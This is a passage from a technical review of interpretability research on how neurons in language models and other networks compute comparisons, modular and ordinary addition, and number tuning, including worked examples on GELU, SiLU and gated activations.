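Casper's transformer and ARC's recurrent networks each learned a single numerical task. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned only to predict text, yet it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) identified the parts of the network that do this. They do not examine whether pre-activations rise or fall with the start year, but their results on single neurons show how easily one could misread a plot of pre-activation against start year.

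GPT-2 also uses a different activation function, GELU, which turns negative pre-activations into small negative numbers instead of zero. Many newer language models use a similar function, SiLU, and multiply two pre-activations together inside each neuron. Several of the earlier conclusions about ReLU networks do not hold for these models.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

Hanna and colleagues generated 10,000 sentences of this form, using 120 nouns such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage" and start years ending in 02 to 98. For each sentence, they added up the probabilities GPT-2 gave to end years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of all other end years. The difference averaged 81.7 per cent. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score on this measure, so they also compared the probabilities of the years just after and just before the start year. GPT-2 gave the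 later year 6 percentage points more on average, which shows that its answer depends on the start year. These figures are averages over nouns and centuries, so they could hide differences between contexts.

Each of GPT-2's 12 layers has 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons. Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find the parts that matter. They ran GPT-2 on the original sentence and on a copy in which the start year ended in 01. They then replaced one component's output along one chosen route with its output from the copy. A component that normally favours years after 32 now favours years after 01, so the score drops. Other routes keep their original values, so the drop measures the importance of that route alone.

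The resulting circuit consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the last four MLPs, numbered 8 to 11. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years. GPT-2 still scored 72.7 per cent when every route outside this circuit carried values from the 01 sentences. The score fell to −36.6 per cent when the circuit received those values and the rest of the network received the original ones.

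In a two-dimensional summary of the MLPs' inputs, the start years run clockwise in order, which resembles the periodic number codes of networks that do modular addition. Removing those two dimensions barely affected the score, and removing all the information about the start year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered it only to 64.7 per cent. The order in the inputs is therefore weak evidence that the neurons use it.

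GPT-2 also uses this circuit when given a sentence of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", and still favours years after 32, even though a war cannot start after it ends. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

### Two curves for each neuron

For a closer look, Hanna and colleagues chose MLP 10, which affects the answer mostly directly. They patched its neurons one at a time and found that most had almost no effect on the score. For the most important neurons, they drew a map with the start year s down the side and the end year y across the top. Each cell shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of y:

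effect on y, given s = a(s) × u(y).

Here a(s) is the neuron's activation for start year s, and u(y) is the neuron's effect on the score of y per unit of activation. The output weights determine u(y), so it is the same for every sentence. Whether the neuron's pre-activation rises with the start year is a question about the neuron's input side, so u(y) does not affect the answer.

Because the map multiplies the two curves, either one can look like the other. Suppose the activation is 1, 2 and 3 for start years 10, 40 and 70, and the effects on end years 20, 50 and 80 are −2, 1 and 3:

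| Start year | Activation | Effect on 20 | Effect on 50 | Effect on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 6 |
| 70 | 3 | −6 | 3 | 9 |

The activation rises with the start year, but the values in the column for 20 fall because the neuron lowers that year's score. Every row rises from left to right, so the neuron seems to give later end years higher scores, but their order is the same for every start year, and the neuron still raises the score for 50 when the start year is 70.

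So no single neuron can make the comparison. If a neuron's effect jumps most sharply between end years 20 and 21, the jump stays there for every start year that gives a positive activation, but a comparison needs the jump to move with the start year.

Neurons in MLP 10 differ in whether they vary with the start year, the end year, or both. The fourth most important neuron promotes later end years whatever the start year, so its response is roughly flat across start years and only its effect rises across end years. The tenth lowers the scores of all end years when the start year is in roughly the last decade of the century, so its response changes with the start year but its effect is nearly flat across end years. The third varies with both years but has no effect for start years from about 10 to 50.

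The comparison between years comes from adding neurons together, and two neurons are enough to make the preferred year y shift with the start year s. If one has activation s + 10 and effect 2y, and another has a constant activation of 1 and effect −y², their sum is 2(s + 10)y − y², which is highest at y = s + 10. For a start year of 32, the peak is at 42. But the score falls equally on both sides of the peak, so 31 and 53 get the same score, although 31 is before the start year.

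A sharp cutoff takes many more neurons. Suppose we want the score to jump by the same amount immediately after each of the 97 start years and stay level everywhere else. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern of jumps, scaled by its activation, so producing 97 separate single jumps takes at least 97 neurons. This is only a rough guide, because GPT-2's real scores are less regular and come from several MLPs. But it fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 together produced an imperfect comparison, while the top 100 or 200 produced a much sharper one.

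Their maps ignore a normalisation step that GPT-2 applies before computing the final scores. When they measured the neurons' effects by path patching, which includes that step, only the sizes of the effects changed.

### The same task with learned features

A later analysis, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, draws the same kind of map for features instead of neurons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained an auxiliary network called a cross-layer transcoder to approximate the outputs of GPT-2's MLPs. It has 589,824 features, only a few of which are active at once. Goodfire picked the influential features using one sentence with the start year 1711, then plotted them for about 100 start years.

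One of these features mainly promotes end years above 60 and shows no clear dependence on the start year, so it can promote 62 even when the start year is 90. Another acts only when the start year is between 6 and 14, so its response rises from zero and then returns to zero as the start year increases. It promotes end years from about 10 to 30.

Narrow features like this one would be consistent with a lookup table, in which the attention heads supply the start year and the MLPs retrieve the years they have memorised as coming after it. Hanna and colleagues had left this possibility open. But the features are not strong evidence about the shape of the neurons' own responses, because a search based on 1711 will mostly find features active near 11, and the transcoder only approximates GPT-2.

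Goodfire's account also shows how easy it is to confuse the two curves. Goodfire describes three of the MLP 10 neurons as having "clear greater-than behavior", although Hanna and colleagues state that no individual neuron computes greater-than.

### Rising pre-activations with falling outputs

GELU and SiLU both multiply the pre-activation z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z,

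SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

When z is large and positive, the multiplier is close to 1 and both functions behave like ReLU. When z is very negative, the multiplier is close to 0 and so is the output. Between zero and the far negative range, the output dips:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −0.000 | −0.072 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.238 |
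| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 1.762 |

GELU reaches its minimum of about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28. At values of z below its minimum point, each function's output falls as the pre-activation rises. As a result, SiLU's output is lower at z = −1 (−0.269) than at z = −3 (−0.142).

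The staircase argument from the first section still partly holds. The output of either function is positive exactly when z is positive, so two rising contributions still give an upward-closed set of inputs with positive output. But outside that set the output is no longer fixed at zero, so a dip in a contribution curve there changes the number that later layers receive.

The rule that paths with non-negative products never lower a later pre-activation fails for SiLU, because it relies on ReLU's slope never being negative. SiLU's slope ranges from about −0.10 to 1.10, so a path with only positive weights can lower the later pre-activation. In the smallest example, one hidden neuron with both weights equal to 1 gives z = SiLU(x), and z falls as x rises towards −1.28.

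GELU also limits what we can learn from the maps of GPT-2's neurons, because the maps use activations. GELU's output is within 0.005 of zero for every pre-activation below −3. The pre-activation of the third most important neuron in MLP 10 could therefore rise, fall or vary irregularly over the start years where the neuron's effect is zero. A plot of the pre-activation would show which, but Hanna and colleagues do not report one.

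### Gated neurons

For a neuron with GELU or SiLU alone, the dip is shallow, and a rising pre-activation gives a rising output everywhere above it. Llama, Mistral, Qwen and many other recent models use gated neurons, where the direction can reverse at any size. A gated neuron computes two pre-activations from the same inputs, a gate g and a second number v, and outputs

SiLU(g) × v.

Suppose g rises from 1 to 2 and v rises from −1 to −0.9. Although both pre-activations rise, the output falls from 0.731 × (−1) = −0.73 to 1.762 × (−0.9) = −1.59. The larger gate magnifies a negative number, which outweighs the small increase in v.

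Whether the output rises or falls with each pre-activation depends on the sign of the other, and for g also on which side of the dip it lies:

| Gate g | Second number v | Output | If only g rises | If only v rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive | output rises | output rises |
| positive | negative | negative | output falls | output rises |
| between −1.28 and 0 | positive | negative | output rises | output falls |
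| between −1.28 and 0 | negative | positive | output falls | output falls |

When g is below −1.28, the directions in the column for g reverse. An analyst can infer a rising output from two rising pre-activations only where both pre-activations are positive.

Whether v rises or falls with the input also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the weights for v and the neuron's output weights leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. Unlike rescaling a ReLU neuron, this turns a rising curve for v into a falling one. Saying that v rises with the input therefore means little unless one also specifies the output weights.

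Gerstner and Schütze instead compare the weights for v with the output weights, and the reversal doesn't change the result of this comparison. In 12 models, they found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to strengthen the direction they detect, while those in later layers tend more towards weakening it. When the gate value g is slightly negative, SiLU(g) is also negative, which can switch a neuron between strengthening and weakening.

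A neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B-0424, an open language model from 2024, shows why the signs matter. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a tool that sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of g and v. This neuron's output weights promote the word "again". Both sets of input weights point roughly opposite to the output weights, so the researchers expected g and v usually to have the same sign. But over about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words), g was positive and v negative 67.7 per cent of the time, and in those cases the neuron suppressed "again".

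Both numbers were negative in 17.3 per cent of cases. Their product is then positive, so the neuron promotes "again". The largest of these activations often came where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for example after "once". The cases with both numbers positive had no obvious pattern, so an analyst who looked only at positive pre-activations would have missed the most interpretable part of this neuron's behaviour.

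### Removing the negative pre-activations

That is one neuron, picked as an example. Kong, Ning and colleagues tested many neurons at once in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They removed negative pre-activations from three language models with gated neurons and measured what the models could no longer do.

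Kong and colleagues focused on neurons whose pre-activations have an unusual distribution. For each neuron, they collected the pre-activations over a body of text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed their Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution, which measures how far the values would have to move to match it. Neurons with a large distance also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. For the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer with the largest distance, Kong and colleagues set every negative gate pre-activation to zero.

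One control did the same to a random 1 per cent of neurons. Another did it to the neurons with the smallest distances, using enough of them to make the model equally bad at predicting text overall. This took 40 per cent of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, 50 per cent in Mistral 7B and 20 per cent in Qwen3 8B.

TSE and BLiMP are grammar tests made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would get 50 per cent.

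| Model | Test | Unchanged | Top 1% | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.4 |

On TSE, which focuses on a few constructions such as subject–verb agreement, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral fell almost to chance. Scores on BLiMP, which covers more of grammar, fell by 2 to 5 points. In Llama, the extra errors in predicting text were mainly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, and much less on nouns and main verbs.

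Kong and colleagues also claim that the pattern reverses for other abilities, which would show that these neurons matter specifically for grammar. On eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading, the top 1 per cent intervention lowered Llama's average score by about 4 points, and the matched control lowered it by about 11. The drops were about 1 and 8 points for Mistral, and about 2.0 and 1.7 for Qwen. The pattern doesn't reverse for Qwen, so the evidence of a specific link to grammar is weak for that model, though convincing for the other two.

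The evidence that negative pre-activations carry information is stronger, because removing them from so few neurons clearly harmed performance on TSE in all three models. Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs instead of removing them. Doing this in 2 per cent of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.5 to 2,277. They conclude that the sign itself matters. However, changing −0.2 to 0.2 moves the value twice as far as changing it to zero, so reversal should do more damage even if the sign itself didn't matter.

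None of these experiments tests monotonicity, because words have no natural order as years do. But Kong and colleagues examined how neurons separate pairs of similar inputs. In Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU without gates, many of the most widely separated pairs had two negative pre-activations. Such pairs made up at least 30 per cent of those examined in every layer but one. They were less common in Llama, where removing the negative values did more damage in layers that had more of them. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because their intervention sets both members of such a pair to zero, which erases the difference between them.

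The dip in GELU raises another difficulty for the pairs in Pythia. Kong and colleagues measured the separation before applying the activation function, and pre-activations of −2 and −0.1 both give an output of about −0.046. Two inputs can therefore have very different pre-activations and still pass almost the same value to the next layer.

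## Modular addition, where the contributions rise and fall

GPT-2's comparison of years and ARC's running maxima both depend on which of two numbers is larger, but size matters much less in addition modulo a number P. This operation adds two whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 and subtracts P if the total is P or more, as a clock does with hours. With P = 7, 3 + 3 is 6 but 3 + 4 is 0, so raising an input by one can change the answer from the largest possible value to the smallest.

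A network could still do this with rising contributions. Three ReLU neurons are enough, with pre-activations a + b, a + b − P + 1 and a + b − P. The second output minus the third is 1 if a + b is at least P and 0 otherwise, so subtracting P times that difference from the first output gives the answer. The trained networks below instead learn contribution curves that are waves, and knowing whether a wave rises or falls as the input goes through 0, 1, 2 and so on tells us almost nothing about it. None of the studies examines whether contributions rise or fall, so this report's remarks about direction apply the idea of monotonicity to their results.

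### Five waves in a one-layer transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer ReLU transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the pairs. The network memorised these pairs early on but began to add the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called grokking.

A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the input runs from 0 to 112. Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embeddings contain sizeable waves at only six, and the later parts of the network use five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network treats each input as an angle and adds the angles, which suits the task because an angle also returns to its start after a full turn. If w stands for 2πk/113, the network combines waves in a and b through the identity

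cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

The score of each possible answer c is then close to a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer, but at a wrong answer they take different values and largely cancel.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the network and measured its loss, which is lower when the network gives the correct answers a higher probability. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 4.7.

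| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| replace the outputs of 433 neurons with single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten directions in the neurons' outputs that match the five frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| remove everything from the scores except the five frequencies | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, and removing any other frequency did not raise it. This is strong evidence that the network relies on these waves and that most of the rest is noise.

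The evidence about single neurons is a little weaker. One frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, which leaves 79 without a good formula. The formulas describe each neuron's output after ReLU and include products of a wave in a and a wave in b. Attention also keeps the pre-activations from splitting exactly into one curve for each input, as it does in Casper's transformer.

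But if a contribution is a pure wave at one of the five frequencies, its correlation with the number itself is at most 0.06, whatever the wave's phase (horizontal shift). At frequency 52, the curve changes direction about 104 times in 113 points, compared with about 74 times for a random shuffle, so this regular curve looks more erratic than noise to the eye.

### Changing the order of the inputs

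A smaller case shows where the regularity is. With modulus 7 and frequency 3, the contribution cos(2π × 3a/7) is:

| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| contribution | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

Now arrange the inputs by the remainder of 3a after division by 7:

| a | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a mod 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
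| contribution | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The curve falls once and rises once. Each input is 5 more than the one before it, modulo 7, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses this rearrangement to compare neurons of different frequencies, since it turns each one into a wave of frequency 1.

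The staircase from the first section also comes back. Let b contribute the same wave, and take only the inputs 0, 5, 3 and 1, over which both contributions fall. The pre-activations are:

| | b = 0 | b = 5 | b = 3 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| a = 5 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 0.40 | −0.28 |
| a = 3 | 0.78 | 0.40 | −0.45 | −1.12 |
| a = 1 | 0.10 | −0.28 | −1.12 | −1.80 |

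The neuron fires for four values of b in the first row, then for three, two and one in the next three rows. Over all seven inputs, it fires on 25 of the 49 pairs. These 25 form a diamond around (0, 0) in the new order and are scattered in the usual one. A curve that is jagged in the usual order can therefore be monotone over part of another order, and its direction is useful again there.

### Why the new order needs its own evidence

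Any curve becomes monotone if we sort the inputs by the curve's height (see the first section), but sorting them by 3a is safer for two reasons.

First, the order comes from a short list. Multiplying every number by 3, modulo 7, preserves addition, because if a + b = c, then 3a + 3b = 3c. The task is therefore the same after this relabelling, which is not true of an arbitrary shuffle. Only six orders starting from 0 come from such a multiplication, and three of them are the other three run backwards, whereas sorting by height can produce any of the 5,040 orders of the seven numbers.

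When the list of possible orders is short, we can also calculate how well the best one would do by chance. A curve of 59 points has 29 possible frequencies, and if its heights were random, the best frequency would explain about 14 per cent of the variance on average. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a network on addition modulo 59. For most of its neurons, one frequency explains more than 96 per cent of the variance in the pre-activations.

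The second reason is that one order works for many neurons. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, 44 neurons share frequency 14. An order from sorting one neuron's curve doesn't carry over like this. Sorting the example by height gives 0, 5, 2, 3, 4, 1, 6. A second neuron of the same frequency might contribute sin(2π × 3a/7), a quarter of a cycle away. In that order, its values are 0, 0.78, −0.78, 0.97, −0.97, 0.43, −0.43.

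I would not count the 44 neurons as 44 independent confirmations. They all receive input from the same embeddings, which contain only six sizeable waves, so few frequencies were available to them. The outgoing weights are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights from these 44 neurons to the answer scores also contain only frequency 14, which the embeddings do not force.

### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

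Nanda and colleagues established which waves enter and leave the neurons, but not how the ReLUs turn the input waves into the output waves. Yip and colleagues explained this for a transformer with constant attention. In that transformer, each pre-activation is exactly the sum of one curve for a and one for b, so the contribution curves involve no approximation.

If both curves have frequency k and phase φ, then with w = 2πk/59,

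cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron of that frequency. The second contains the sum that the network needs, but at half the required frequency. Yip and colleagues found that a neuron's outgoing weights form a wave in c whose phase is almost exactly 2φ. Adding up many such neurons then approximates an integral:

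When φ goes once around the circle, ∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a sum that estimates the area under a curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and its output times the wave in c sets the height. This estimate needs phases all around the circle, so at any step along the rearranged axis, about half of the neurons' contributions must be rising and half falling. Counting rising and falling curves would therefore reveal nothing about the network.

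The approximation is good in the main network, with a relative error between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error without running every input, but the limit was 0.48 to 0.70, more than ten times the actual error. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how neighbouring rectangles compensate for each other.

They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starts. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency in its incoming and outgoing weights. Of those 100, the phases doubled cleanly at every important frequency in 78, and they were roughly evenly spaced in only 54.

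The small part of each pre-activation outside the main wave also matters. For some pairs, cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero, and all neurons of that frequency barely respond. A formula for the answer scores explains 86 per cent of their variance if it includes this weakness and 98 per cent if it doesn't. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a second, smaller wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency, which helps with exactly those pairs. Replacing each curve with its best single wave would have removed this correction.

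### The same waves in other networks

McCracken and colleagues trained ordinary feedforward networks and two kinds of transformer, each with one to four hidden layers, on many moduli. In all of them, the first layer's pre-activations were close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. The feedforward networks kept 100 per cent accuracy when the neurons of every layer were replaced with sums of such waves. In the transformers, later layers also needed waves in a + b. Changing b shifts a wave in a + b along the a axis, so whether a neuron with such a wave has a pre-activation that rises or falls with a depends on b.

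They argue that all these networks follow one abstract algorithm. Each neuron has its own ordering of the numbers and fires on a stretch of neighbours in that ordering. The correct answer lies where the stretches for different frequencies overlap. If the frequency divides the modulus, the stretches become exact remainder classes. For example, with modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave depends only on the remainder when a is divided by 6. They estimate that the number of frequencies needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

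The evidence for the waves is broad, but the claim of a single algorithm is weaker than it sounds. The definition of a stretch allows almost any length, so it rules out little. McCracken and colleagues also accept that networks can implement the same template with different circuits.

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same kind of waves in a recurrent network and shows, by intervening on the weights, that accuracy depends on these waves. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a transformer trained on compositional arithmetic and plots one neuron's pre-activation for every pair of inputs. The plot nearly matches the predicted wave of frequency 11, though one neuron doesn't establish that the others follow the same pattern.

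Recent papers examine whether the waves had to appear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that they are sufficient. ReLU neurons with one cosine for each input, random phases and matching outgoing weights give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the neuron's random starting weights largely decide which one wins. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with a single neuron need not produce a single frequency. This does not cast doubt on the much larger networks with 512 neurons, but it does mean that an analyst has to check each network for the wave.

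### Helices in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found waves in three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, even though ordinary sums do not wrap around. They used all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models' internal representation of a number fits a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period is the distance after which a wave repeats, so a wave of period 10 depends only on a number's last digit.

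They checked the fit by giving GPT-J the wrong first number, replacing that number's representation with the fitted one for the right number, and measuring how much the score of the correct answer recovered. The helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own representation and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. They also fitted a helix after shuffling the order of the numbers, and it had no such effect. A claim about order needs this control, which shows that the formula isn't flexible enough to succeed with an arbitrary order.

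GPT-J has no gates, so each neuron has one pre-activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected the 4,587 neurons that mattered most, about 1 per cent of the total, and fitted each pre-activation with

z(a, b) ≈ sum over t = a, b and a + b of [a multiple of t, plus one wave in t for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100].

That is 27 adjustable numbers for 10,000 pairs. With the fitted values for these neurons and the average output for all others, the model did about 75 per cent as well as with the real pre-activations. The fits rely mainly on separate waves in a and b in layers 14 to 18, and on waves in a + b from layer 19 onwards. It is still unknown how the separate waves produce the waves in a + b.

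The multiple of a makes a trend possible again, but even a small wave can stop the contribution from rising at every step. A wave of period 10 with amplitude A can drop by up to 0.62A from one number to the next. To offset this, the linear part must gain at least that much per step, or about 61A from 0 to 99, which is 30 times the distance between the wave's peak and its trough. A curve could therefore have an obvious upward trend and still fall several times in every ten numbers. Smoothing is legitimate here because the periods are known. Averaging over each run of ten consecutive numbers removes the waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 exactly and leaves the slower trend.

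Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a model would use waves for ordinary addition because a straight line requires too much precision. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations that explained 99.7 per cent of the variance, but adding numbers along it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence at best, since a model that depended on the line might have learned a more precise one. The three-neuron solution to modular addition would have the same weakness, because it works only if the network computes the sum to within half a unit.

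### Digits, months and misleading peaks

The fits do not show which algorithm the models use. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models add digit by digit, and describes neurons in Llama 3 8B that respond to a particular digit in a particular place. One detects a 2 as the last digit of the second number. Its response also repeats every ten numbers. If it responded to exactly one last digit, 5/9 of its variation would lie at periods 2, 5 and 10, so the helix formula would capture a good part of the response even though it isn't a smooth wave. Another neuron detects a 0 in the tens place of the first number. An ideal version would be on from 0 to 9 and off from 10 to 99, which is a falling curve, but it would switch on again at 100.

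Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker fits to the sum in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models and suspected that its gated neurons allow other methods.

A peak at period 10 is not enough to show that a model uses the last digit. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Among several networks they trained on the same text, an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer. Yet a linear classifier did no better than chance at recovering the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, because the differences among numbers ending in the same digit obscured the signal. Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred too much from such peaks.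 That seems unfair, since Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured how much the model's performance suffered, but the warning does apply to studies that rely on the peaks alone.

An order that is well supported in one part of a model can be wrong for another part. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 8 + 6 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving round the circle. The addition takes place in layer 18, where the model uses the same 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. These neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and none has a period of 12, the number of months in the calendar.

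To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from questions about months into plain addition problems. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the model answered with the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never answered with a month. They could also change the answers to month questions by adjusting waves they had located using addition alone, but they had to make the waves ten times their normal size.

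One month after January is also February, but the sum is 2 instead of 14. A plot of these neurons against the calendar month of the answer would put both cases at the same point, even though a neuron with period 5 or 10 responds to them differently.

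## Units that respond to the number of dots in an image

Asking whether contributions rose or fell told us little about the modular-addition networks, because the contributions were waves. The question was more useful in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks*, where Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) studied units (neurons) in an image network that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. They explained these peaked responses as sums of earlier responses that only rise or only fall as the number of dots increases. Unlike most of the research above, this study used direction in its own explanation.

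Such a network receives only pixels, so each point on a curve of response against number is an average over many images with the same number of dots. The average can hide differences between those images. The curve also usually shows outputs after ReLU instead of pre-activations.

### The network, the images and the test

Kim and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier with five convolutional layers. Each layer applies small sets of weights, called filters, at many positions across the image. According to their summary in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), they made an untrained version by shuffling the weights of a trained one. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys any arrangement that training gave them.

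The images and the test go back to Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, who had looked for number-selective units in a network trained to recognise objects. They showed it 16 numbers of items from 1 to 30 in three sets of images:

- dots of random size and spacing
- dots with the same total area and density at every number
- items of different shapes whose convex hull, the smallest outline without dents that encloses them all, has the same area at every number

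Each set had seven images for each number, making 336 images across all the sets. A unit counted as number-selective if an analysis of variance found a significant effect of number on its response (p < 0.01), but no significant effect of the image set and no significant interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) were number-selective.

Number-selective units can appear without training. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with Kim and colleagues' study, repeated this kind of test on AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, 7.7 per cent of units were number-selective before training and 5.7 per cent after it. Training made the selective units more sharply tuned.

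A unit can pass the test even if its response only rises or only falls from 1 dot to 30. Its preferred number, the one with the highest average response, is 30 if the response rises and 1 if it falls. Only a preferred number between 1 and 30 shows that the response is not monotone.

### How a peak arises

Let n be the number of dots, and suppose that a unit receives input from a rising unit u = ReLU(n − 4) and a falling unit v = ReLU(4 − n). With weights of −1 and −1 and a bias of 3, its pre-activation is 3 − u − v:

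| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| v | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| pre-activation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The falling and rising units both connect through negative weights, so the falling unit's contribution rises with the number of dots and the rising unit's contribution falls. The falling unit therefore lowers the pre-activation when there are few dots, and the rising unit lowers it when there are many, which produces a unit tuned to 4 dots.

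In this example, changing the two weights makes the slopes steeper or shallower, but the peak stays at 4 as long as both weights are negative. Curves that bend gradually are more flexible. Take a falling response 36 − (n − 1)² and a rising response 36 − (7 − n)², and add them with positive weights:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| falling | 36 | 35 | 32 | 27 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
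| rising | 0 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 |
| falling + rising | 36 | 46 | 52 | **54** | 52 | 46 | 36 |
| 2 × falling + rising | 72 | 81 | **84** | 81 | 72 | 57 | 36 |
| falling + 2 × rising | 36 | 57 | 72 | 81 | **84** | 81 | 72 |

The peak moves towards small numbers when the falling response has more weight, and towards large numbers when the rising one does. The same two inputs can therefore produce units with many different preferred numbers. The bends are necessary because two straight lines add up to another straight line, which has no peak between its ends.

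Kim and colleagues found rising and falling units in the earlier layers of the untrained network and tested the account in two ways. In a simulation, they added rising and falling responses with random weights and obtained units tuned to various numbers. In the network itself, they found that units preferring small numbers received stronger input from falling units, and units preferring large numbers received stronger input from rising units, as in the table.

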